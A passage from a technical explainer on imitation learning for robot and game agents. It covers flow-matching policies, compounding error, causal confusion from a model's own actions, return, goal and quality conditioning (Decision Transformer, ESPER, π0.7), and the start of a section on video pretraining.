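1. Take a recorded action chunk $a$ with its observation $o$, and draw an array of random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same shape.
2. Draw a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and mix the two arrays: $x_u=(1-u)\,\varepsilon+u\,a$.
3. Give the network $x_u$, $u$ and $o$, and let it predict the direction from the noise to the action, $a-\varepsilon$.
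4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error,

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\,\|v_\theta(x_u,u,o)-(a-\varepsilon)\|^2\,\big].$$

If the recorded action is a single number, $-1$, the noise is 0.5 and $u=0.4$, then the mixed value is $-0.1$ and the target is $-1.5$. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and adjusts it in small steps along the direction the network predicts. With ten steps, each one adds a tenth of the network's output, which is recalculated every time.

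The network still predicts an average, but only over recordings that could have produced the current mixed value. In the example with the post, there is a 0.69 probability that a value of 0.2 at $u=0.5$ came from a demonstrator who steered right. By $u=0.9$, the same value almost certainly did. Noise that starts above zero therefore ends at $+1$, and noise that starts below zero ends at $-1$. Half of the samples go each way, and none hits the post. If three quarters of the demonstrators had steered right, three quarters of the samples would too.

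The method also works for other continuous targets. *Mask World Model* (2026) first uses flow matching to predict simplified future video frames and then trains the same network to produce chunks of 36 actions.

Modelling several strategies at once may not be the main practical benefit. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies, which also refine noise into actions, and found that the policies rarely produced clearly separate alternatives.

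### Closeness to the demonstrators

Flow matching has the same optimum as the log loss, the demonstrators' own mixture of actions, and neither loss has a term for reward. In the two-route example, the log loss for a policy that takes A with probability $p$ is

$$L(p)=-0.8\ln p-0.2\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.8$. The clone copies the 80/20 split and earns $8-5\times0.8=4.0$ per trip, half of what a return maximiser earns.

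| Policy | Probability of A | Loss | Mean payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour clone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.50 |
| Almost always B | 0.01 | 3.69 | 7.95 |
| Always B | 0 | infinite | 8.00 |

In this example, any change that raises the payoff also raises the loss. More recordings from the same drivers would only bring the clone closer to their 80/20 split. Taking the clone's most probable action instead of sampling lowers the payoff to 3, because that action is always A. Variants such as posterior behavioural cloning change how much probability the policy keeps on uncertain actions, which affects later fine-tuning with reward.

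Copying is a sensible objective when the demonstrators are good at the task. Even then, no clone is perfect, and a small prediction error can greatly reduce return.

### Compounding error

Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps and pays between 0 and 1 at each step. On the demonstrator's own trajectories, the clone chooses a different action with average probability $\epsilon$ per step. The probability that it deviates at least once is then at most $\epsilon H$. After deviating, it may reach situations that the demonstrations don't cover and, in the worst case, earn nothing more. Since this costs at most $H$,

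$$J(\pi_{\text{demo}})-J(\hat\pi)\le \epsilon H^2 .$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, the clone can lose at most 10 of the 100 available points. With the same error rate and 1,000 steps, it can lose every point. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that losses of this order occur in a process with only three states.

One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the clone acts and the demonstrator specifies what to do in the situations the clone reaches. If mistakes are easy to recover from, the gap then grows only in proportion to $H$. But the demonstrator has to remain available throughout training.

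Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary cloning can often do as well. They analyse the log loss instead of counting wrong actions. For a deterministic demonstrator and $n$ recorded trajectories, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{demo}})-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner can choose from. $H$ doesn't appear in the formula. If the task pays 1 for success and nothing otherwise, $R$ is 1 and a longer task needs no extra demonstrations. If every step pays up to 1, then $R=H$ and the gap grows linearly.

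The proof compares whole trajectories. Until their first disagreement, the clone and the demonstrator make the same choices and therefore face the same situations. The probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control, so an error measured on the demonstrations also applies to the clone's own behaviour, without an extra factor of $H$.

The result depends on three conditions. The set of available policies has to include the demonstrator's policy, the model has to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, and the demonstrator has to be deterministic. If each step has a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $H$, which makes the overall growth quadratic again. If the demonstrator chooses randomly, the number of trajectories needed can also grow with $H^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation algorithm avoids this in the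 worst case. The growth is milder if the random choices make little difference to the return.

Their experiments support the favourable case. They cloned agents trained by reinforcement learning in Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and in the Atari game BeamRider. The performance gap between clone and demonstrator, adjusted for reward scale, didn't grow with episode length. A foundation agent's data are messier, because recordings from many people and programs together resemble one highly random demonstrator.

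### Why continuous actions are harder

The argument about the first disagreement fails when actions are real numbers. Outputting 0.3001 instead of 0.3 counts as a disagreement, so the clone is almost certain to disagree from the start. The outcome depends on whether the environment shrinks or enlarges the difference. If an error of 0.1 millimetres grows by 10 per cent per step, it reaches about 12 millimetres after 50 steps and 1.4 metres after 100.

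*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such growth can occur even in systems that naturally damp disturbances. In its construction, two systems look alike in the demonstrations, but the correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the demonstrator. Any smooth, deterministic clone can therefore make errors in operation that are exponentially larger, in $H$, than those it makes on the demonstrations.

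This also applies to offline reinforcement learning, because the missing information is not in the data. But the theorem shows only that some systems are hard, and a given robot task may not be one of them. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid the problem. Even simple cloning can work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Diffusion policies and action chunking, in which the robot carries out several predicted actions before looking again, reduced the error in their simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied data as remedies for the same problem. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential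 growth in error.

Dividing actions into bins, as Gato does, makes them discrete again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the rounding error grows only polynomially with $H$, provided the system is stable and the policy changes gradually between similar states. Learned action codes can violate the second condition even if their average rounding error is small, while simple bins are less likely to do so.

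Lazzati and colleagues investigated why chunking helps in practice. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, policies that predicted one action at a time succeeded in 68.9 per cent of attempts, and chunked policies in 89.2 per cent. Policies that made a new decision at every step, based on an observation from several steps earlier, succeeded in 94.0 per cent. This result counts against the usual explanation that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions.

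Old observations help for two reasons. First, the cloned policy had accumulated less error when they were recorded, so they are closer to the demonstrations. Second, human demonstrators pause, for example between gripping a drawer handle and pulling it. The image hardly changes during the pause, so the current image alone doesn't show how long the policy has been waiting, whereas an older image still shows the hand approaching.

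A delay alone did not match chunking on every task. On Tool Hang, a precise assembly task, single-step policies succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time, delayed policies 51.6 per cent and chunked policies 75.2 per cent. Lazzati and colleagues attribute chunking's remaining advantage to an averaging effect, because a chunked model learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations. Choosing the delay at random at every step raised success to 71.8 per cent, which recovered most of that advantage.

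In these experiments, prediction error was a poor way to choose between policies. On several Libero tasks, single-step and delayed predictions matched held-out demonstrations about equally well, yet chunking greatly improved the success rate.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Predicting from the history causes another problem, which would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. In a recording, past actions are evidence of what the demonstrator knew. The model processes its own past actions in the same way, although they provide no such evidence.

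*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being shown the location, learns to open each box half the time and to expect a prize whichever it opens. When the model acts, it predicts the prize with certainty but finds the frog half the time.

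The location of the prize is a hidden cause of both the expert's action and the result. Write $\theta$ for such a hidden fact. Their remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which removes one factor from the usual calculation:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

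The model can then learn from the effects of its action but not from the fact that it took it. Ortega and colleagues tested this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model happens to play machine 3 first and wins nothing. The probability it should then assign to machine 3 being the best works out as follows:

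| Treatment of the model's own action | Before playing | After choosing machine 3 | After machine 3 pays nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As evidence | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| As an intervention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

If the model's own action counts as evidence of which machine is best, a machine looks better after the model plays it and loses than it did before. The model therefore tends to repeat its early choices. In two of three twenty-round runs, it settled on a wrong machine. When its actions were treated as interventions instead, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

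To train such a model, Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, in which the model acts, its action enters the history, and the expert then reveals what the right action would have been. The loss compares the model's prediction with the expert's action. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger corrects errors in unfamiliar situations, whereas counterfactual teaching addresses a problem that affects even a model that predicts the expert perfectly.

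A model cannot learn the same things from recordings alone. If the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a case where the hidden fact was different. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the developer must add assumptions about what the demonstrators knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that the problem can be fixed without an expert's help during training, and that further training on a model's own outputs also affects it.

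A related mistake can occur with fully recorded data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a driving model whose input includes the dashboard brake light. The expert brakes for a hazard on the road, which switches on the light, but the model may learn to brake whenever the light is already on.

Treating actions as evidence does no harm if the instruction and the camera images reveal everything the demonstrator knew. The risk is greatest when demonstrators relied on something the model cannot observe, such as the feel of an object or an earlier conversation.

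### Comparing pretraining on the same robot data

Developers can also change what a model learns by hiding part of its input during pretraining. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on robot data in *LA4VLA*. In ordinary vision-language-action training, one instruction accompanies hundreds of images, so a policy can learn to act from the images and largely ignore the words. A policy they trained this way moved in the instructed direction in 98 per cent of cases, but in only 35 per cent when they kept the instruction and replaced the image with one from the opposite movement.

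The researchers cut 9,560 recorded demonstrations into short movements such as lifting or pushing, described each in words, and kept the 33,116 segments that passed human checks. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on these segments in several ways, with the same architecture and training budget. Every version learned to predict the actions using flow matching, but the versions differed in whether the model saw the camera images, and in what order. The researchers then fine-tuned every version in the same way for the final tasks.

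| Pretraining on the 33,116 segments | Meta-World (%) | LIBERO (%) | Real robot (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 38.3 |
| With images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 48.3 |
| Without images | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 |
| Without images, then with images | 86.8 | 96.3 | not reported |
| Both kinds mixed | 87.5 | 95.8 | 83.3 |

Removing the images improved the results on all three sets of tasks, and combining both kinds of pretraining improved them further, though the differences on LIBERO are small. The real-robot result comes from only 60 trials per version, but a gap of 33 percentage points is too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, the real-robot tasks favour the method. The scene looks the same whichever button, shelf or grid cell the instruction names, so a policy that neglects language will often fail.

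Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, start from the same diagnosis but withhold the instructions instead, training the action-producing part of the model with images alone before adding instructions in a second stage. In a simulated pick-and-place test with unfamiliar objects, this model succeeded 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when everything was trained together from the start. Since withholding images and withholding instructions both help, the benefit may come from making the model learn each relationship separately, in either order.

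Unlike the previous two experiments, *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the prediction target, by pretraining with an inverse dynamics loss before ordinary cloning. The model first learned from 20,000 robot episodes without instructions, recorded for other tasks, and then from 5,000 demonstrations with instructions. On the SIMPLER benchmark, its average score for grasps and completed tasks was 33.3 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for the same architecture trained only on the demonstrations. For completed tasks alone, the scores were 20.8 and 14.5 per cent.

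After pretraining on 30 hours of random movement by a real robot, success at pushing a toy pumpkin rose from 21 to 61 per cent, averaged over normal and altered scenes. This shows an advantage of inverse dynamics over behaviour cloning, which is that it can use data nobody would want a robot to copy. The simulated comparison is weaker evidence about the loss itself, because the baseline was not trained on the 20,000 additional episodes. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the extra data would require pretraining a second model on those episodes with next-action prediction.

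## Conditioning on returns, quality labels, goals and instructions

A cloned policy reproduces the mix of good and bad behaviour in its data. Developers can often get better behaviour from the same recordings, still using a prediction loss, if the model's training input also describes how well the recorded behaviour went or what it achieved. At run time, the user sets this description to a desirable value, such as a high score.

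Let $z$ be the description and $\mu(a\mid s)$ the frequency of action $a$ in state $s$ in the recordings. A model that fits the data perfectly then follows Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a\mid s,z)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(z\mid s,a)}{P(z\mid s)} .$$

The fraction is greater than 1 for actions that led to the requested outcome $z$ more often than average, so conditioning raises the clone's probabilities for those actions. The resulting probabilities still depend on how common each action was in the data.

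### Decision Transformer

The best-known early version conditions on return. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned each recording into the sequence

$$\hat G_0,s_0,a_0,\hat G_1,s_1,a_1,\dots,\qquad \hat G_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}r_{t'},$$

where $\hat G_t$ is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from step $t$ to the end. It is easy to calculate for a finished recording. The transformer learns to predict each action from the preceding items.

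At run time nobody knows the future return, so the user supplies a target return. If the target is 90 and the first action earns a reward of 5, the next target is 85. The same network can play well or badly depending on the target, and in several tests the achieved return followed the target closely.

Chen and colleagues compared their model with cloning all the data, cloning only the best part, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method that deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. In the Atari games, 100 is a professional player's score. In Key-to-Door, the agent has to pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward in the third. The Key-to-Door figures are success rates after training on 1,000 random trajectories.

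| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning everything | Cloning the best part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Key-to-Door | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% | 69.9% |

The "best part" is the top 10 per cent of the data for Atari and the successful episodes for Key-to-Door. The Atari agents learned from only 1 per cent of a large dataset, so discarding 90 per cent of that left very little to learn from. With more data, selecting the best recordings worked about as well as conditioning on return. On eight simulated control datasets, cloning the best 10 per cent scored slightly higher on average than Decision Transformer. Much of the benefit of return conditioning can therefore come from imitating the better recordings, while the rest help the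 network to generalise.

Return conditioning also works well when rewards arrive late. When Chen and colleagues moved all the reward in one locomotion task to the final step, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's hardly changed, from 107.6 to 107.3. CQL has to pass value estimates back one step at a time, whereas Decision Transformer's return-to-go includes the final reward at every step.

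### Multi-Game Decision Transformer

Choosing a target return by hand becomes awkward with many games, because a good score in one may be impossible in another. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum et al., 2022) solved this by placing the return after the observation in the sequence, so that the model also learns to predict it. The training data contained 4.1 billion steps from 41 Atari games, recorded as reinforcement learning agents progressed from beginner to expert.

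To act well, the agent needs a return that is both high and plausible in the current situation. Lee and colleagues take the model's predicted distribution of returns and tilt it upwards:

$$P_{\text{expert}}(G\mid\cdot)\ \propto\ P_\theta(G\mid\cdot)\,\exp\!\Big(\kappa\,\frac{G-G_{\text{low}}}{G_{\text{high}}-G_{\text{low}}}\Big),\qquad \kappa=10 .$$

The weighting factor for the highest return is about 22,000 times that for the lowest, but a return to which the model assigns zero probability stays at zero. Without any change to training, the agent samples a target return from the reweighted distribution, samples an action given that target, and repeats both steps after the next observation.

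A single model with 200 million parameters reached 126 per cent of human performance, averaged over the middle half of its scores. The training data averaged 101 per cent on the same measure. The model outscored an otherwise similar behaviour clone in 31 of the 41 games. In a smaller version of the experiment, a conditioned model trained on all the data also beat a clone trained on the best tenth. Agents trained on a single game still performed best. The researchers had the resources to train each model only once.

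Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on five new games, using 1 per cent of each game's data. It did better than models pretrained with CQL or with several losses for learning representations of the screen. Larger versions also adapted better, while CQL did not consistently improve with size. These results were encouraging for developers who want one objective that works across many tasks and model sizes. However, Atari games are nearly deterministic, which matters a great deal for return conditioning.

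### When a high return was luck

In the two-route example, route A pays 12 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, while route B always pays 8. All 20 recordings with a return of 12 used route A. A model conditioned on 12 therefore always chooses A, and the formula confirms it:

$$\pi(A\mid 12)=0.8\times\frac{0.25}{0.20}=1 .$$

With a target return of 12, the driver earns 3 on average, less than the plain clone's 4. It selects B and earns 8 when the target is 8.

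| Method | Probability of A | Mean payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain behaviour clone | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Condition on a return of 12 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Condition on a return of 8 | 0.00 | 8.00 |
| Tilt returns upwards, with $\kappa=10$ and bounds of 0 and 12 | 0.97 | 3.17 |
| Clone the best 20 trips | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Choosing a high return automatically repeats the ambitious user's mistake of treating the payoff of 12 as evidence of skill. More recordings don't help as long as the routes' frequencies and payoffs stay the same.

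Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain the error in terms of the environment. Selecting only the recordings that ended with a return of 12 removes every trip on which route A yielded nothing. In the selected data, A appears to yield 12 every time, and no real policy could produce such data. Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning can reliably deliver an outcome only if selecting recordings by that outcome leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. In the example, a return of 8 meets this condition but a return of 12 does not.

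Their remedy, called ESPER, has three steps:

1. One network sorts trajectories into clusters. Its loss rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises clusters that help to predict the environment's random outcomes.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict actions given this average instead of the return that the trajectory happened to get.

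In the two-route example, the ideal clusters are the two routes. Every trip by A, including the lucky ones, is labelled 3 and every trip by B is labelled 8, so asking for the highest label selects B. Fine-tuning methods that condition on an estimated advantage, such as the one used for Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, also replace a single outcome with an estimate of the average.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 for building a tile of 128. The return-conditioned agent scored 0.57, CQL scored 0.70, and ESPER scored 0.81. Training the return-conditioned agent on all 5 million frames instead of 5 per cent of them didn't improve its score. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its opposing losses make training sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

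### Conditions for return conditioning to work

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, turn these intuitions into a guarantee. Let $f$ be the target return, and let each step pay between 0 and 1 over $H$ steps. They assume that:

- the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least $\alpha$ from each starting state;
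- at each step, the environment departs from a deterministic rule with probability at most $\epsilon$;
- the target falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the shortfall from the target then satisfies

$$\mathbb E[f]-J(\pi_f)\le \epsilon\Big(\frac1\alpha+2\Big)H^2 .$$

If the environment is fully deterministic and the user requests the best achievable return, the policy is optimal. But the user has to know that return, and the data have to contain it. Route A's payoff differs from its most common value a quarter of the time, and a payoff of 12 occurs on a fifth of trips. After rescaling the payoffs so that the largest is 1, the bound is $0.25\times(5+2)=1.75$, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the largest payoff.

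Sometimes no target produces the best policy. Suppose a good action succeeds 90 per cent of the time but appears in only 10 per cent of the recordings, while a bad action succeeds 10 per cent of the time and appears in the rest. Successes with each action then make up 9 per cent of all recordings, so a policy conditioned on success picks each action half the time. It succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts, when always picking the good action would succeed in 90 per cent. Conditioning on failure does worse. Conditioning on success improves on the clone, which would succeed 18 per cent of the time, but the gain is limited because the demonstrators chose the bad action so often.

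Coverage can be a problem even in a deterministic environment. If a good trajectory requires many good choices in a row, random behaviour will almost never produce one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic example in which the number of recordings needed grows like $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so 20 steps require ten billion recordings. For methods that learn action values, the data need only contain the individual good steps, which can come from different recordings.

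Return conditioning works well when the data are already fairly good. Trained on only 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen with a simulated hand, Decision Transformer beat the reinforcement learning methods that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. But the value-based methods did much better in a maze where the recorded behaviour was highly random.

### Joining good parts of different trajectories

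The maze illustrates the problem of *trajectory stitching*. Suppose that in one group of recordings, the agent starts at an entrance, reaches a junction half the time, and always takes the wrong turn there. In another group, it starts elsewhere, passes through the same junction, and always takes the correct turn to the goal. Together, the recordings show how to get from the entrance to the goal, but no single recording shows the whole route.

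A value-based method learns from the second group that the junction is worth 1. It then passes this value back to the entrance, because the first group shows how to reach the junction. This step-by-step calculation is called dynamic programming. A return-conditioned model does not pass values back in this way. Every recording that began at the entrance returned 0, so the model has no training examples of a return of 1 from there.

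Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse a case in which the user requests a return of 0 at the entrance, then raises the target to 1 at the junction. A policy that considers only the current state reaches the goal half the time. Decision Transformer can fail completely, because its input includes the history and no trajectory from the entrance took the right turn. Re-estimating the target at each step, as Lee and colleagues do, could help at the junction but would not direct the agent there.

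In simulations of a point moving around a wall, a policy without history could join two kinds of trajectory when the usual behaviour at the start already led towards the useful second half. The policy failed when the researchers added many trajectories that led away from that second half. Decision Transformer, which uses history, failed even in the easier case. But history is often useful. Removing it cut Decision Transformer's Breakout score from 267.5 to 73.9.

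*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) describes stitching as generalisation to pairs of states and goals that never occur together in training, and argues that even very large datasets and models do not necessarily provide it. It proposes data augmentation, which builds extra training examples from existing recordings. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) presents a method that estimates the probability of reaching the goal and maximises it. This improves stitching by restoring some of the maximisation that a purely predictive objective leaves out.

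### Goals and hindsight relabelling

Conditioning on returns requires rewards, which most recordings lack. A goal, such as "the cup is on the shelf", can come from the recording itself. If a robot tries to put a cup on the left shelf but puts it on the right one, the recording is still a successful demonstration of putting a cup on the right shelf. Treating a result from later in the recording as if it had been the goal is called *hindsight relabelling*.

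Let $\phi(s)$ be the goal that state $s$ achieves, for example the position of the cup. For each step $t$, the developer picks a later step $t'$ and minimises

$$-\log\pi_\theta\big(a_t\mid s_t,\phi(s_{t'})\big),\qquad t'>t .$$

A recording with 100 actions and 101 states contains 5,050 pairs of a state and a later state, so even aimless behaviour yields many training examples. *RvS* (2021) puts goal conditioning and return conditioning in one framework, in which the extra input is either a later state or an average future reward.

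Relabelling is also useful in reinforcement learning. In Hindsight Experience Replay (Andrychowicz et al., 2017), the agent replaces the goal of a stored attempt with something it achieved and recalculates the reward. This gives an agent that would otherwise have received only zeros some successes to learn from. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) notes that this creates a natural curriculum, since the agent reaches easy goals at first and harder ones as it improves. The agent still maximises return, and relabelling only changes which task it learns about from each piece of experience.

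*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions behind its method: each goal has a yes-or-no reward, and a known function identifies the single goal that each state achieves. The goal "the cup is on the shelf" fits these assumptions, but "carry the cup without spilling" doesn't, because the final state may not show whether anything spilled on the way.

The luck problem also affects conditioning on goals. Suppose a dataset contains 90 attempts to throw a ball into a bin from across the room, of which 9 succeed, and one recording in which the robot carries the ball to the bin. Nine of the ten recordings that end with the ball in the bin are throws. A policy conditioned on that goal learns to match this proportion, so it throws 90 per cent of the time and succeeds in only 19 per cent of attempts, although carrying would always work.

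Language instructions are a more convenient way to specify a goal, and they can describe things that no single image shows. But the instruction "fold the shirt" accompanies recordings of both neat and clumsy folding, so a policy conditioned only on the instruction reproduces their average quality. The policy needs another input to specify that the folding should be good.

### π0.7: labels for how well and how fast

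The robot model π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, combines all these kinds of conditioning. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion parameters. Its loss is still a prediction loss, approximately

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},C_t)\big],$$

where $a_{t:t+H}$ is a chunk of 50 actions, $o_{t-T:t}$ is the recent observations, and $C_t$ is the prompt. The formula contains no reward, so everything that steers the robot towards good behaviour is in $C_t$.

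| Part of the prompt | Value during training | Value at run time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task and current subtask | Written descriptions | The user's instruction, with subtasks from a person or a separate planner |
| Speed | Length of the recorded episode, in bins of 500 steps | A length shorter than about 85% of recorded episodes of the task |
| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether this segment contains a mistake | No |
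| Subgoal images | Later frames from the recording, or generated images | Generated images |
| Control mode | Joint or gripper commands | Chosen for the task |

These labels make failed episodes usable. If the robot drops a shirt, the model learns which actions accompany "mistake: yes", and the user then requests "mistake: no". Since this label applies to a segment rather than a whole episode, the good parts of a failed episode can still serve as examples of good behaviour. The requested speed is fast but well within the range that the data cover.

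The researchers randomly leave out parts of the prompt during training, so the model also works without them. This allows a technique called classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the labels. If $C^-$ is the prompt without the labels, the guided policy is roughly

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid C)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid C)}{\pi(a\mid C^-)}\right)^{\beta},$$

with $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2.

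The two-route example shows why guidance can help. If each trip is labelled by whether it paid anything, 20 of the 40 paid trips used A and 20 used B, so a policy conditioned on "paid" chooses each route half the time and earns 5.5 on average. Guidance with $\beta=1.7$ reduces the probability of A to about 0.09 and raises the mean payoff to 7.57. But guidance strengthens the label's effect, whatever it is, so if the label is "paid 12", the policy still always chooses A.

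Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. They sorted human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent and on all of them. With the labels, performance kept rising as they added worse data, whereas without the labels the larger datasets could make the model worse. This is good evidence that, at least on this task, the labels let the model benefit from poor demonstrations without copying them.

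### Subgoal images and coaching in words

A subgoal image shows what the scene should look like a few seconds later. During training, the real images come from the end of the current segment a quarter of the time, and from a random moment within the next four seconds the rest of the time. This is a form of hindsight relabelling that uses images as goals. Predicting actions with a subgoal image is close to inverse dynamics, which is easier to learn, so the researchers include subgoals in only a quarter of the training examples.

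At run time, a separate 14-billion-parameter world model, built on an image-generation system, generates the subgoal images from the current view and the instruction. The robot requests a new image when the subtask changes or after four seconds. Each image takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four high-end processors, so the robot keeps moving while it waits.

The images help most when an instruction conflicts with common patterns in the data. The recordings showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave, but never the reverse. Generated images were critical when the researchers asked π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge.

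People can also coach the robot in words. π0.7 made only partial progress when told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. Ai and colleagues then used those instructions to train a planner that issues the steps itself. Across five tasks, the robot performed about as well with the planner as with live coaching, and training the planner required no new recordings of robot actions.

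It is hard to say exactly how new such tasks are. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that a search of the training data found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as related recordings in an outside dataset. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks, compared with 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

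### The comparison with reward-tuned specialists

Physical Intelligence had previously used reinforcement learning to fine-tune separate π\*0.6 models for laundry, espresso making and box building. A single π0.7 model performed about as well as these specialists without being fine-tuned for any of the tasks. On the harder laundry task and on box building, it also succeeded more times per hour than the specialists did.

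π0.7 learned partly from episodes that the π\*0.6 models had generated during their own reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues call this a kind of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the behaviour of others. Reward had therefore already helped to produce some of the behaviour that π0.7 learned to predict, so its results do not by themselves show that good prediction can replace reward maximisation.

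Neither the paper nor the announcement states how many hours, or what share, of the training data came from the specialists. When the researchers removed all episodes collected while evaluating earlier models, performance fell on all the specialists' tasks, most clearly in successful attempts per hour. This test doesn't isolate the specialists' contribution, because it removed other robots' autonomous attempts along with the specialists' episodes. Removing the speed, quality and mistake labels also hurt performance.

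The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a predictive model can combine the skills of several reward-trained specialists and sometimes work faster than they do. Testing whether the model would have reached this level without them would require a version of π0.7 trained without the specialists' episodes but with all the other autonomous data.

### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

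This objection applies less to the shirt-folding test, which measures transfer to a different robot. Most of the folding data came from a small two-armed robot. The researchers then ran π0.7 on a pair of longer, heavier UR5e industrial arms, for which they had collected no laundry-folding data. With subgoal images, the model folded shirts in 80 per cent of attempts.

For comparison, ten experienced operators controlled the same arms remotely, with three attempts each and no practice. They averaged 375 hours of experience with other tasks and robots, but had never folded a shirt with these arms. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. Their average score for partial progress was 90.9 per cent, slightly higher than the 85.6 per cent for π0.7.

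With about 30 human attempts, the uncertainty is roughly 14 percentage points either way, so the closeness of the two success rates is partly a coincidence. The test also compares first attempts, and the operators would probably improve with practice. Still, π0.7 did more than replay its recordings. Operators on the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better.

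## Pretraining on video that has no action labels

Behaviour cloning and the conditioning methods all need recordings that include the actions. Most recorded behaviour is plain video, such as a cooking lesson or an hour of someone playing a game. It doesn't record which keys the player pressed or how hard the cook gripped the knife, and it includes no rewards, so a developer can't use it directly to clone behaviour or maximise return.

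OpenAI's *Learning to play Minecraft with Video PreTraining* points out that text already contains its "action labels", which for a language model are the next words in the sentence. With video, a developer can guess the missing actions, learn a code that stands in for them, predict only the frames, or estimate from frames alone how likely a goal is to be reached. Each approach still needs some recordings with real actions, but far fewer than behavioural cloning would.

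### Guessing the missing actions

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) is the classic example of the first approach. Contractors played Minecraft while software recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements. The researchers used this small dataset to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. The model then labelled 70,000 hours of online video, and a policy learned to clone the guessed actions $\hat a_t$. The two losses are

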